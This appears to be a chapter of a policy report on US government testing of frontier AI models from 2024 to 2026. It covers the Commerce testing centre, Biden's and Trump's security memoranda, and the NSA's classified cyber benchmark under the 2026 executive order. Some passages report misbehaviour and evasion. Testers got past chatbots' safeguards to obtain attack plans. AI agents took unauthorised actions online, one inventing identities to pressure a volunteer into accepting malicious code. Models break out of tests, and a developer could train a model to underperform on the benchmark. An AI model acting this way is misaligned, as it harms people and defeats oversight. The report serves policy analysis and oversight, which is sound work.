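The first public objection came from Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, who wrote to two White House officials on 26 June asking them to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the centre's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He supported the NSA's new role and wanted the two bodies to work together. The GLM-5.2 assessment came out three weeks later, but there is no evidence that his letter led to its release.

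In early August, five Democratic senators wrote to the administration about its wider approach to limiting access to advanced models (Washington Examiner, *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*, 2026). On 13 August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, sent Lutnick more specific questions. He asked why both directors had left, why the web page had been removed and why reports had been blocked. He also asked how the department would handle Chinese open-weight models while the centre had no permanent director.

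Khanna complained mainly that the centre had stopped reporting on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The GLM-5.2 assessment supports this, since it covers general ability, cyber attacks, hijacking and safeguards but not censorship, which the first DeepSeek evaluation had included. The omission matters less for CBRN and cyber risk, but it suggests that the centre can drop a subject from its public reports even when the Action Plan explicitly asked for it.

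Khanna asked for answers by 1 September. No reply from Lutnick has been confirmed, and a letter from a member of the minority party cannot compel him to answer.

### A new name and a small budget

In September 2026, Trump began calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence", and federal agencies adopted the term. NIST edited its main AI page, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), on 30 September, and the centre was using its third name by 16 October. On its current page, "SI" replaces "AI" throughout the remit, but the centre's main tasks seem unchanged. The third name also omits "safety", which Lutnick had removed in 2025.

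AP puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI. Transformer gives about $15 million for 2026. The difference comes from a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which the centre is spreading over two years. Transformer says AISI has almost six times as much money as the centre. Both comparisons imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

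Excluding the loan, the centre has the same $10 million it had in March 2024, when it had no agreements with developers. It now has at least five, and the Chinese models to test as well. AISI also has more than three times as many staff as the centre. The shortage of staff may matter more than the shortage of money, because a realistic test like Zero Energy is much harder to build than to run.

### Closer to the White House

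On 8 November 2026, AP reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. AP cited two former officials who knew about the discussions and spoke anonymously. They described the arrangement as informal, so the centre presumably remains part of NIST on paper. Trump had already put a new Super Intelligence Force in charge of coordinating federal work on AI.

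Critics told AP that the White House could politicise the centre's judgements on dangers from cyber attacks to biological weapons. They fear officials might alter or tone down findings that would embarrass the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to assess the dangers. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice sees a wider move to treat model safety as a national security matter, which allows the government to make decisions in secret.

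Others think the centre would gain prominence, and perhaps money, by being closer to the president. The dispute over Mythos and Fable supports the claim about prominence. When the centre reported only through the Commerce Department, it tested a model that the government was about to block, and hardly anyone with influence seems to have used the results. Advisers might be more likely to read the findings if they received them directly.

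The argument about money is weaker. The White House can ask for a larger budget, but Congress has to approve it. Congress may also be less willing to pay for an evaluator whose results it isn't allowed to see.

The critics' fear of interference is reasonable, but the centre was already exposed to it before the new arrangement. The White House removed a director in April and the administration restricted publication in June, both while the centre formally answered to the Commerce Department. Its place inside NIST gave it little protection. Regular publication would protect it better, because outside experts could notice if the centre suddenly dropped a subject or its conclusions did not match its scores. The centre could publish overall scores for American models after their release, as it did for o1 in 2024, and keep the dangerous details secret.

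## The 2024 security memorandum and the joint classified tests

The Commerce Department's testing centre runs unclassified tests, but some risks are hard to judge without classified information that other agencies hold. On 24 October 2024, Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (the 2024 memorandum), which divided the testing between the centre and those agencies. A national security memorandum is a president's written instruction to agencies on security matters. As with an executive order, a later president can withdraw it without Congress's approval.

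Section 4.8 of the 2023 order had called for this memorandum, but the memorandum was a separate document and stayed in force for 501 days after Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Who had to test what

Section 3.3 of the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains the testing tasks. These are the main ones, with deadlines counted from the day of signing:

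| Agency | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Develop rapid classified tests of whether models could speed up cyber attacks | 21 February 2025 (120 days) |
| Energy, through NNSA | Seek to develop rapid tests for nuclear and radiological risks | 21 February 2025 (120 days) |
| Energy, through NNSA | Complete first evaluations of a frontier model | 22 April 2025 (180 days) |
| Commerce centre | Test at least two frontier models before release, if companies cooperate | 22 April 2025 (180 days) |
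| Commerce centre | Issue guidance for developers on measuring and managing dangerous abilities | 22 April 2025 (180 days) |
| Energy, Homeland Security and the Commerce centre | Write a roadmap for classified chemical and biological tests | 22 May 2025 (210 days) |
| Energy | Set up a pilot project for classified chemical and biological tests | 21 July 2025 (270 days) |
| Energy and the Commerce centre | Report their findings to the president, separately | 21 July 2025 (270 days), then yearly |

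Biden also made the centre the government's main point of contact for AI companies. He assigned unclassified cyber testing to the centre, classified cyber testing to the NSA, and both kinds of nuclear-risk testing to the Department of Energy. The law firm Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives the same account of the memorandum.

If a company offered a new model for testing, the centre would check whether the model helped with cyber attacks or with biological and chemical weapons. NSA and NNSA could run their secret tests on the same model and would then have 30 days to give the centre their results, as far as secrecy rules allowed. If any agency concluded that people could use the model to harm public safety significantly, the centre would tell the company and pass on advice about reducing the risk. The company would still decide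 whether to release the model.

The nuclear instructions were the most detailed. NNSA was to have facilities for classified and unclassified tests, automated evaluations, an interface for human red-teamers, and the legal and technical means to move companies' models into its facilities quickly. It had to test each model more or less as the company supplied it and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning that might improve its performance. Testing after fine-tuning gives a better idea of what an attacker with the weights could achieve.

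NNSA had to complete its first evaluations within 30 days of a model becoming available at the right level of classification, so a slow transfer could still delay the results until after the model's release.

Biden named no lead agency for classified chemical and biological tests, and he asked for a roadmap before any took place. Homeland Security would advise on whether proposed tests were feasible and help interpret the results, while Energy would provide experts and facilities. The roadmap had to include safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for weapons development. The United States has promised by treaty not to develop biological or chemical weapons, and a secret programme to find out whether a model can design them could look like a violation. This may be why Biden wanted the roadmap first.

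### The TRAINS taskforce

On 20 November 2024, the centre announced a taskforce for joint work, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). Section 3.3 does not call for one, but NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* presents it as a way of putting the memorandum into practice. The centre chairs the taskforce, and its first partners were:

- the Defense Department, including NSA and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office;
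- Energy, with ten national laboratories;
- Homeland Security, with CISA;
- the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency.

The Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) lists the laboratories, including Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three that design nuclear weapons. The members were to work together to develop new tests, assess risks and run red-teaming exercises, covering CBRN and cyber risks, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

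Combining staff in this way makes sense because few people have all the necessary skills. A weapons scientist can recognise a correct answer but may not know how to get a model to perform at its best. One of the ten laboratories, Pacific Northwest, sent a research psychologist and the leader of its generative AI work. The psychologist, Jessica Baweja, expected the taskforce to let experts evaluate models before their release, according to PNNL (2024).

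Very little is public about the taskforce's classified work. On 4 May 2026, NIST updated its announcement to say that TRAINS had kept expanding and had participants from more than 10 agencies, but it did not name the new ones. The next day, NIST said that evaluators from across government regularly gave feedback through the taskforce. It added that the centre's agreements with companies "support testing in classified environments", though this does not establish that any such test has taken place. NIST did not say in either statement how many joint tests the members have run, on which models, or what they found.

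These statements are good evidence that the taskforce was active in spring 2026. In June, the centre was still evaluating models internally and coordinating with other agencies, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, Hindustan Times' reprint of the Wall Street Journal's report on the publication halt. It is unconfirmed whether TRAINS itself still meets.

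### Biden's instructions under Trump

Every deadline for the memorandum's testing tasks fell after Trump took office, the first by 32 days, so his officials decided whether to do the work. Shaw (2025) pointed out in *The National Security Memo on AI* that a president could informally tell agencies to stop carrying out parts of the memorandum without rescinding it. After the 2023 order was revoked, a speaker on the Just Security podcast episode *Trump's AI Strategy Takes Shape* described the memorandum as "still in place", but that does not show that agencies were following it.

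Lutnick's staff probably drew on Biden's memorandum for the remit that he gave the Commerce centre in June 2025. The memorandum had already made the centre the companies' main contact for testing, and both texts list cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons in that order. The memorandum left nuclear risk to the Department of Energy, which would explain why the new remit does not mention nuclear weapons.

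The evidence is stronger for some tasks than for others. The centre's test of OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, could count as one of the two tests that Biden required. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, so it very likely completed the required two, though perhaps not by the deadline. NNSA continued to test Claude and helped Anthropic build its nuclear classifier. There is no public sign of the chemical and biological roadmap or the pilot project. The yearly reports may exist, since officials would have sent them to the president through his national security adviser and had no duty to publish them.

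### The replacement of June 2026

On 5 June 2026, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (the 2026 memorandum), which "rescinds and replaces" Biden's memorandum and its associated guidance. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) shows that the 2026 memorandum's main purpose is to get better AI to soldiers and intelligence officers faster. Biden addressed his memorandum to the Secretary of Commerce, among others, but Trump did not include the secretary among the 15 officials he addressed.

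The table compares the testing clauses of Biden's memorandum with those in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026):

| Subject | 2024 memorandum | 2026 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with AI companies | Mainly through the Commerce centre | Defense, Energy, NSA and the Director of National Intelligence form partnerships with willing companies |
| Unclassified tests before release | Commerce centre tests at least two models | No such task |
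| Classified cyber tests | NSA develops them | No such task |
| Nuclear and radiological tests | Energy develops and runs them | No such task |
| Classified chemical and biological tests | A roadmap and a pilot project | No such task |
| Red-teaming | NNSA builds an interface for human red-teamers | Partnerships with companies "may include" joint exercises |
| Test methods | Guidance for developers on measuring dangerous abilities | Standard methods for national security AI, due 3 October 2026 |
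| Facilities | NNSA infrastructure for testing models | A roadmap, due 3 September 2026, that should include a test range |
| Sharing results | With the Commerce centre within 30 days | No such rule |
| Reports on test findings | Yearly, from Energy and the Commerce centre | No such task |

Most of the remaining testing checks whether the government can depend on the AI it uses, not whether the AI could help an attacker. Trump requires AI in national security to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

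Some of the clauses are broad enough to allow tests for danger as well. The joint red-teaming exercises come under a clause on helping companies secure their models, for example against distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's answers. The Energy Department shares responsibility for these partnerships, so NNSA could use an exercise to look for nuclear risks. The test range is for "national security use cases", which might include checking what an enemy could do with a model. But the published text does not require either use, and the range depends on money from Congress.

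*What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, by Council on Foreign Relations fellows Vinh Nguyen and Horowitz, interprets the change differently. Nguyen, a former NSA official, writes that Biden routed the testing of frontier models through NIST, while Trump's approach "brings testing in-house". That is only partly right, because Biden had already given the classified tests to NSA and NNSA and left agencies responsible for testing the AI they used themselves. Trump kept agencies responsible for testing the AI they used, but he did not transfer the Commerce centre's tests for dangerous abilities to the security agencies.

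Michael Horowitz, who helped write Biden-era policy at the Pentagon, sees "more continuity than change" in the new memorandum. Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told Breaking Defense (*Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*) that he did not consider it a dramatic break either. Their view is reasonable for the military's own use of AI, which both men were discussing, but it does not fit the CBRN tests.

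### The classified annex

The 2026 memorandum is also to have a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues", due on 3 September 2026. Biden's memorandum had one too, partly about countering adversaries' use of AI. The new annex may include CBRN tests of companies' models, and officials would have good reason to keep the details of nuclear tests secret. They would have less reason to hide the unclassified tests that Biden assigned to Commerce. Since the public text omits those tests, Trump probably did not order them in the annex either. It is unconfirmed whether officials have issued the annex.

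If the annex contains no CBRN tests, the loss of Biden's instructions affects some agencies more than others. The Commerce centre still has its instructions from Lutnick and the AI Action Plan. The 2026 order, which Trump signed three days before the memorandum, gave NSA a new cyber testing task. NNSA can continue under its general authority, but no published presidential instruction now requires its tests. The classified chemical and biological tests are in the weakest position, because they had no lead agency and may never have started.

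A clause on contracts could cause NNSA another problem. Trump told security agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against his policies, such as the rule that no company may be able to disable an AI system the military depends on. The best-documented partner in NNSA's nuclear tests is Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop limits on using its model in lethal autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year, including for "test and evaluation arrangements", so the tests could continue even if the clause would otherwise end a contract they depend on.

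### Why the memorandum outlasted the order

The White House has not publicly explained why Trump kept Biden's memorandum for so long, so any answer is inference. In January 2025, Shaw predicted that most of the memorandum's testing provisions might survive because they imposed no duties on companies and focused on national security, where policy tends to change less between presidents. The 2023 order, by contrast, had required companies to report to the government, and the Republican platform had promised to repeal it.

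When Trump revoked the order, he sent Biden's national security memoranda for review. After that, keeping the AI memorandum required no decision, which is probably one reason it remained in place. It also contained much that the new administration was likely to want, including measures against Chinese espionage and support for building data centres.

Shaw's explanation is plausible, but making the tests voluntary would not have been enough to protect the memorandum. Most of the testing tasks in the 2023 order also required nothing of companies, and they ended because Trump revoked the whole document. The same may have happened to the memorandum's testing clauses in 2026. Horowitz and Shanahan told Breaking Defense that the dispute with Anthropic shaped the new memorandum. If Trump replaced Biden's text mainly to set new rules for contractors, the CBRN tests may have ended without anyone deciding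 that they were a bad idea.

Some officials may also have wanted to reduce the Commerce centre's role. Hindustan Times reports that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and his allies were seeking more say over model evaluation, and notes that the new memorandum's section on AI threats omits the centre. That motive could explain why Commerce lost its tasks, but not why Energy lost the nuclear ones, since the Secretary of Energy still has several duties under the memorandum. Officials may have moved the nuclear tests to the annex or assumed that NNSA would continue them without instructions.

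## The 2026 order: the National Security Agency tests for cyber risk

Trump's 2026 memorandum dropped the NSA's instruction to develop classified cyber tests, but Executive Order 14409 (the 2026 order), which he had signed three days earlier, on 2 June, gave the agency a central role in judging how well AI models can attack computer systems. The order also lets developers have the government test their most capable models before release. The administration had revoked the 2023 order as an obstacle to innovation, so it needed a kind of testing that it could distinguish from regulation.

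### The models of spring 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model could find and exploit previously unknown software flaws. Instead, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026), the company shared a preview with 150 key players in cyber defence, hoping they could fix the flaws before criminals or foreign governments found them. Other developers soon had models with similar abilities.

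US intelligence agencies also tried Mythos on their own systems. Senator Mark Warner told a hearing on 11 June that it "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours", and attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, the NSA's director. An unnamed official gave a more modest account, saying that Mythos identified some flaws within hours but could not necessarily exploit them in that time (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). The dates of these tests are not public, so it is unclear whether the tests influenced the order.

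Trump had planned to sign an earlier draft on 21 May, but he rejected it hours before the ceremony. He told reporters that America was ahead of China and he didn't want "to do anything that's gonna get in the way of that lead". David Sacks, his former AI czar, reportedly led the opposition.

The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer released it to others. The signed order allows up to 30, although some industry officials had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR. The only other notable change BGR found was a requirement that agencies consult the Secretary of Commerce as well as the director of NIST. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at the firm, concluded that Sacks "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway".

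Sacks called the shorter window "a game changer" because companies could take part without delaying their releases. Thirty days is probably enough to run a hard test, though not to build one. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, took 42.6 hours. Twelve runs of that length would take about 21 days one after another, or less if evaluators had enough computers to run them at the same time. But AISI spent five months building the network, so the NSA would need its tests ready before the model arrived.

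### Section 3, step by step

The testing scheme is in section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave three bodies 60 days, until 1 August, to set the scheme up: the Treasury, the NSA (for the Defense Department) and CISA (for Homeland Security). They had to consult Commerce, but the order does not mention the department's testing centre. The scheme works as follows:

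1. **Benchmark.** The agencies develop and maintain a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models.
2. **Threshold.** They determine how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes this determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and, as appropriate, others in the Defense Department.
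3. **Designation.** A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered.
4. **Access.** The developer of a covered model can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners".
5. **Partners.** The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who receive the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

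The order's wording leaves some doubt about the NSA director's role. The sentence that gives him the decision follows a phrase about setting the threshold, and the step on individual models mentions only "the Federal Government". However, Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) describes him as responsible for deciding which systems meet the threshold, and most commentators agree. He probably does make that decision in practice, since few other officials could apply a secret benchmark.

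The order's 30-day period ends when the developer plans to give the model to trusted partners, which may be well before the public gets it. Many accounts instead describe the 30 days as a period before public release. The order sets no length for the partners' early access and no minimum for the government's, so a developer that offered the government two days would still comply.

The label also matters in section 2, which directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools. These include, "where appropriate", covered frontier models, the same models that worry the government most.

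Under its final clause, section 3 does not authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. In SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*, Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck calls voluntary review the "legal ceiling" without Congress, because existing national security laws offer no obvious basis for making companies submit models. Ball and Frazier reached a similar conclusion about the Defense Production Act. But the clause limits only section 3, so the government keeps its other powers, including export controls, which the administration used against Anthropic ten days later.

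### Cyber risk and nothing else

The benchmark measures only cyber ability. Section 3 does not mention chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so a model that was poor at hacking but excellent at explaining how to make a nerve agent would fall below the threshold. When the White House finished the framework in August, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) also described the tests as cybersecurity assessments.

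This narrow scope probably reflects the alarm over Mythos and the NSA's expertise. The Commerce testing centre and NNSA can continue their CBRN tests, but under weaker instructions.

A covert exercise by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, shows how a cyber test can miss a physical danger. In spring 2026, its staff asked Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to help plan attacks, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. Two models suggested a vehicle bomb and two a drone attack on the electrical grid, each in under 12 hours. All four at some point refused requests, removed information or suspended the account, but the testers got around the safeguards each time. Experts confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the grid attack would have an effect.

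None of these plans depended on breaking into a computer. The testers ran one test per model, and FedScoop does not mention a comparison with what they could have found online, so the exercise is poor evidence of uplift. It is better evidence that the public versions of these models could give a kind of dangerous help that the NSA's benchmark does not measure.

### How it differs from the 2023 order

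| | 2023 order | 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Mainly computing power used in training, as a provisional stand-in for dangerous ability | Result on a cyber benchmark |
| Tester | Mostly the companies, which reported results to Commerce | The government, with the NSA in the leading role |
| Secrecy | Definition and threshold public, company reports confidential | Benchmark and threshold classified, framework unpublished |
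| Risks covered | CBRN, cyber attacks and loss of human control, among others | Cyber attacks |
| Open-weight models | Covered | Left out of the framework |
| Compulsion | Companies had to report | Companies choose whether to take part |

The new trigger is better in one respect, because a benchmark measures something much closer to what officials care about than training compute does. But it comes later. Commerce would have known about a large model months before it was ready under the 2023 order, whereas the government may now first hear about one when its developer asks whether it is covered.

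Biden's order required companies to report but gave no agency the right to test their models. Trump's order requires nothing of companies, but it tells agencies to build a test and arrange to run it on unreleased models. If developers cooperate, the government could learn more under this voluntary scheme than it would have from Biden's compulsory reports.

The order's new element was giving an intelligence agency the leading role in testing frontier models before their release. The Commerce testing centre had already evaluated unreleased models, which the law firm Ropes & Gray overlooks when it calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with such testing.

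### A framework that few people may read

The White House met its 1 August deadline for the framework but would not reveal its contents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials reviewed the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Three sources told Axios that only participating companies would get the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

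The administration also told developers that the testing programme would not include open-weight models. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross called for worldwide adoption of American open models on the same day. Excluding open models is hard to justify on security grounds, because a developer cannot recall one after releasing it, which makes testing before release more valuable. It is unclear whether the NSA can still run its benchmark on open models outside the programme, though it would not need permission to download them.

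Secrecy is easier to justify for the benchmark than for the framework. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them and stay below the threshold. The questions might also reveal which kinds of attack the NSA considers most dangerous. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) accepts that some of the secrecy may be unavoidable.

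The framework is a set of rules for cooperation on matters such as confidentiality and who gets early access. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. A White House official did not claim that the framework was classified, but told Axios that the government would not necessarily share unclassified material with everyone. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

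Semafor noted that the secrecy might also force companies that were not at the briefing to decide whether to join without knowing the terms. In a Fortune article about smaller laboratories' complaints, Nolan (2026) reported critics' fear that Washington may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that outsiders would not learn the criteria, the trusted partners or the reasoning behind any result. The government could answer most of these complaints by publishing the rules while keeping the test questions secret.

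Outsiders also cannot check how the government will keep a model contained during a test. The order requires protections against leaks, theft and misuse by insiders, but does not specifically require testers to stop a model from attacking outside systems. On the day of the August briefing, AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of its 122 test runs. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities and used them to press a software volunteer to accept malicious code. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. The October guidance from the NSA, CISA and the Commerce testing centre deals with such incidents but is voluntary.

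By early September the secrecy had led to a lawsuit against federal agencies (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, criticised the framework. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) confirmed that the White House had still not released the framework, and there is no public sign that it has done so since.

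### Who is taking part

No company is publicly known to have given the government a model under the finished framework. On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference that the agency wanted "access to all the models" and that many conversations with developers were under way. He did not name the companies or say whether any had provided an unreleased model. Defense One points out that "access" could mean using a model through a service its developer controls, running it on government computers or using it in security tests of classified networks.

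Companies cooperated with the government before the framework existed. The government worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google gave officials its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before releasing it. Semafor reported that the framework was expected to mirror evaluations already under way. If it does, the order may have had more effect on who runs the tests than on what companies do.

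Developers also tell the NSA about dangers in other ways. In early December the agency urged operators of sensitive networks to move to stronger encryption immediately, after leading AI companies privately reported previously unknown weaknesses in current systems, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office said the recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The companies' reports support the argument that voluntary cooperation can work. But the companies chose what to report, and nothing suggests that a government test would have found these weaknesses.

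### The NSA as tester and user

The NSA is well qualified for this job. It employs people who break into foreign computers and people who defend American ones, and it can run tests that use classified information. The 2026 memorandum gave the agency's AI Security Center a role in helping companies protect their data centres and models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Neither the order nor the memorandum puts this unit in charge of the benchmark, though it would be a natural choice.

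In October, ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* referred to the NSA's "Super Intelligence Security Center". This is presumably the same unit, renamed when federal agencies adopted Trump's new term for AI.

But the NSA also wants to use the models it assesses. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that officials were testing whether Mythos could break into well-protected foreign networks. One former senior official said stopping this work would have been "unilateral disarmament". The agency was also using Mythos to test the defences of US military networks.

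This dual role gives the NSA a good reason to find out what a model can do, and experience that a civilian tester would lack. It also creates a conflict of interest, because an agency that wants a powerful hacking tool for itself may prefer that other countries get it late or not at all, and may be reluctant to reveal a flaw it could use for spying. The December warning shows that the NSA sometimes puts defence first in public. Because the benchmark is secret, outsiders could not tell if the agency put offence first instead.

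Non-American developers may be especially uncomfortable with the NSA's role. Ropes & Gray warns that giving a model to a US signals-intelligence agency could raise security concerns in a developer's home country. A European company might refuse for that reason, even if it would have been willing to work with NIST.

### The suspension of Anthropic's models

On 12 June, ten days after signing an order that made testing voluntary, the administration directed Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 widely, while only a limited group could use the more capable Mythos 5.

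Forlini reports that the export controls effectively took both models off the market. This is probably because a company that serves the public online cannot easily check every user's nationality. The government then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before they became available again nearly three weeks after the directive.

The restrictions also affected the NSA, which was supposed to judge such models. Parts of the agency temporarily lost access to Mythos 5, one of the most important.

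The episode shows that the administration can restrict a model even though the order creates no licensing system. The administration relied on a different power and did not use the new benchmark, which was not due for another seven weeks. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider the suspension when assessing how willingly companies will comply with the voluntary scheme.

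The suspension could make companies more or less willing to take part in testing. A company might submit its next model early to settle any security problem before release and avoid a sudden ban. Or it might decide that showing officials a dangerous result is the surest way to get its model blocked. But refusing to take part doesn't protect a company from export controls, so the suspension probably encourages cooperation on balance. Cooperation under this pressure is less voluntary than the order's wording implies.

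### Britain waits for access

In September, news outlets reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. According to The Indian Express, AISI wrote in a letter that month that Anthropic had made clear no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. British ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access.

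In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not list them all, so AISI's access to Mythos 5.1 remains unconfirmed. AISI's December results for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra show that it could test at least two of OpenAI's most capable models.

Even a short loss of access would have had drawbacks for the United States. AISI has built some of the most demanding cyber tests that any government has publicly described, and it publishes results that the NSA would keep secret. If the US government reviews each model first, British testers have less time before release, and companies may receive AISI's warnings too late to act on them.

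The 2026 order provides for the government to help choose trusted partners, but it does not give the White House power to decide which foreign bodies may test a model. Axios could not establish whether foreign governments would qualify as partners. Narayan was confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but acknowledged that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

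### Company auditors and the Super Intelligence Force

Two announcements in the autumn gave more people a say in model safety but created no new government tester. The first was the White House accord of late September, a voluntary agreement with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. On 3 December the companies met officials and agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An independent committee of each company's board is to review compliance by 31 January 2027.

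The companies also agreed to announce controls to keep their models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. These controls are a response to models that break out of their tests. They would not show whether a model could help someone attack a company or make a weapon. An auditor might look at that too, but the companies choose and pay the auditors, and the announced milestones do not include giving the auditors' findings to the NSA.

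The second announcement came on 4 October, when Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. He put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. AFP's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reproduces the announcement, which also names leaders from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, but none from the Department of Commerce. Clayton also heads the intelligence community, which includes the NSA, so his appointment probably strengthens the NSA's position in any argument about who should test AI.

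The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role. If that period began with the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027. The Force will also review how companies report breaches and other incidents to the government, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. It does not test AI, but it can recommend a different division of testing work under existing legal powers. The White House is not presenting it as a regulator, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*.

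### Who checks the NSA

On the usual reading of section 3, the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves nobody outside the agency with the expertise to catch errors. A threshold set too high would let a dangerous model escape attention, and one set too low would waste the NSA's time on models that pose little threat.

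Christopher Koopman, who runs a pro-technology think tank called the Abundance Institute, makes a related complaint on behalf of developers: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." This is true of a model that the NSA can already use, but the agency can't run its benchmark on an unreleased model without the developer's help. The label imposes no legal duty, but it could hurt a company if customers or insurers learned of it, or help one that wanted to advertise its model's power.

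The Federation proposes sending the evaluation standards to outside assessors at federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and cleared staff. These centres do not rely on AI developers for money, but several depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They could catch technical mistakes but would be less reliable as a check on what the department wants.

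The order also contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners. A bank or software company that receives a powerful model weeks before its rivals can repair its systems first, and perhaps improve its products. The Federation wants NIST to publish criteria based on what an organisation does. Such criteria would let companies see whether they qualify without revealing anything about the benchmark.

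Another weakness of the order is that it relies on existing funds. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear what resources the agencies would have for building the benchmark. It noted, for example, that the Treasury had not specifically requested money in its 2027 budget for the order's new clearinghouse for software flaws. The NSA may be better placed than the Treasury. In May the White House approved a secret $9 billion request for computer chips for the spy agencies, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026). The agencies wanted the chips to make full use of the latest models, but they could also use them to run tests.

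The Congressional Research Service warns that the scheme could also miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days proves too short. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) defends the order as giving the government an "early look" at certain powerful models, which is fair as long as their developers agree to take part. Ropes & Gray expects pressure to grow on companies that stay out, because voluntary schemes with many members tend to become the standard everyone must meet. That pressure will work best on large American companies that sell to the government and least well on foreign developers.

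Cairncross argues that a compulsory system would be worse. He told the Black Hat conference that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and, because AI moves so fast, would be "obsolete 48 hours" after completing the approval process. He prefers a flexible structure in which companies and officials share information and respond quickly. His objection is strong against a law that fixes the test questions or the passing score, but much weaker against one that only requires companies to submit their models and lets the NSA keep updating the test. A bill introduced in November would make reviews compulsory.

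## Bills that would write testing into law

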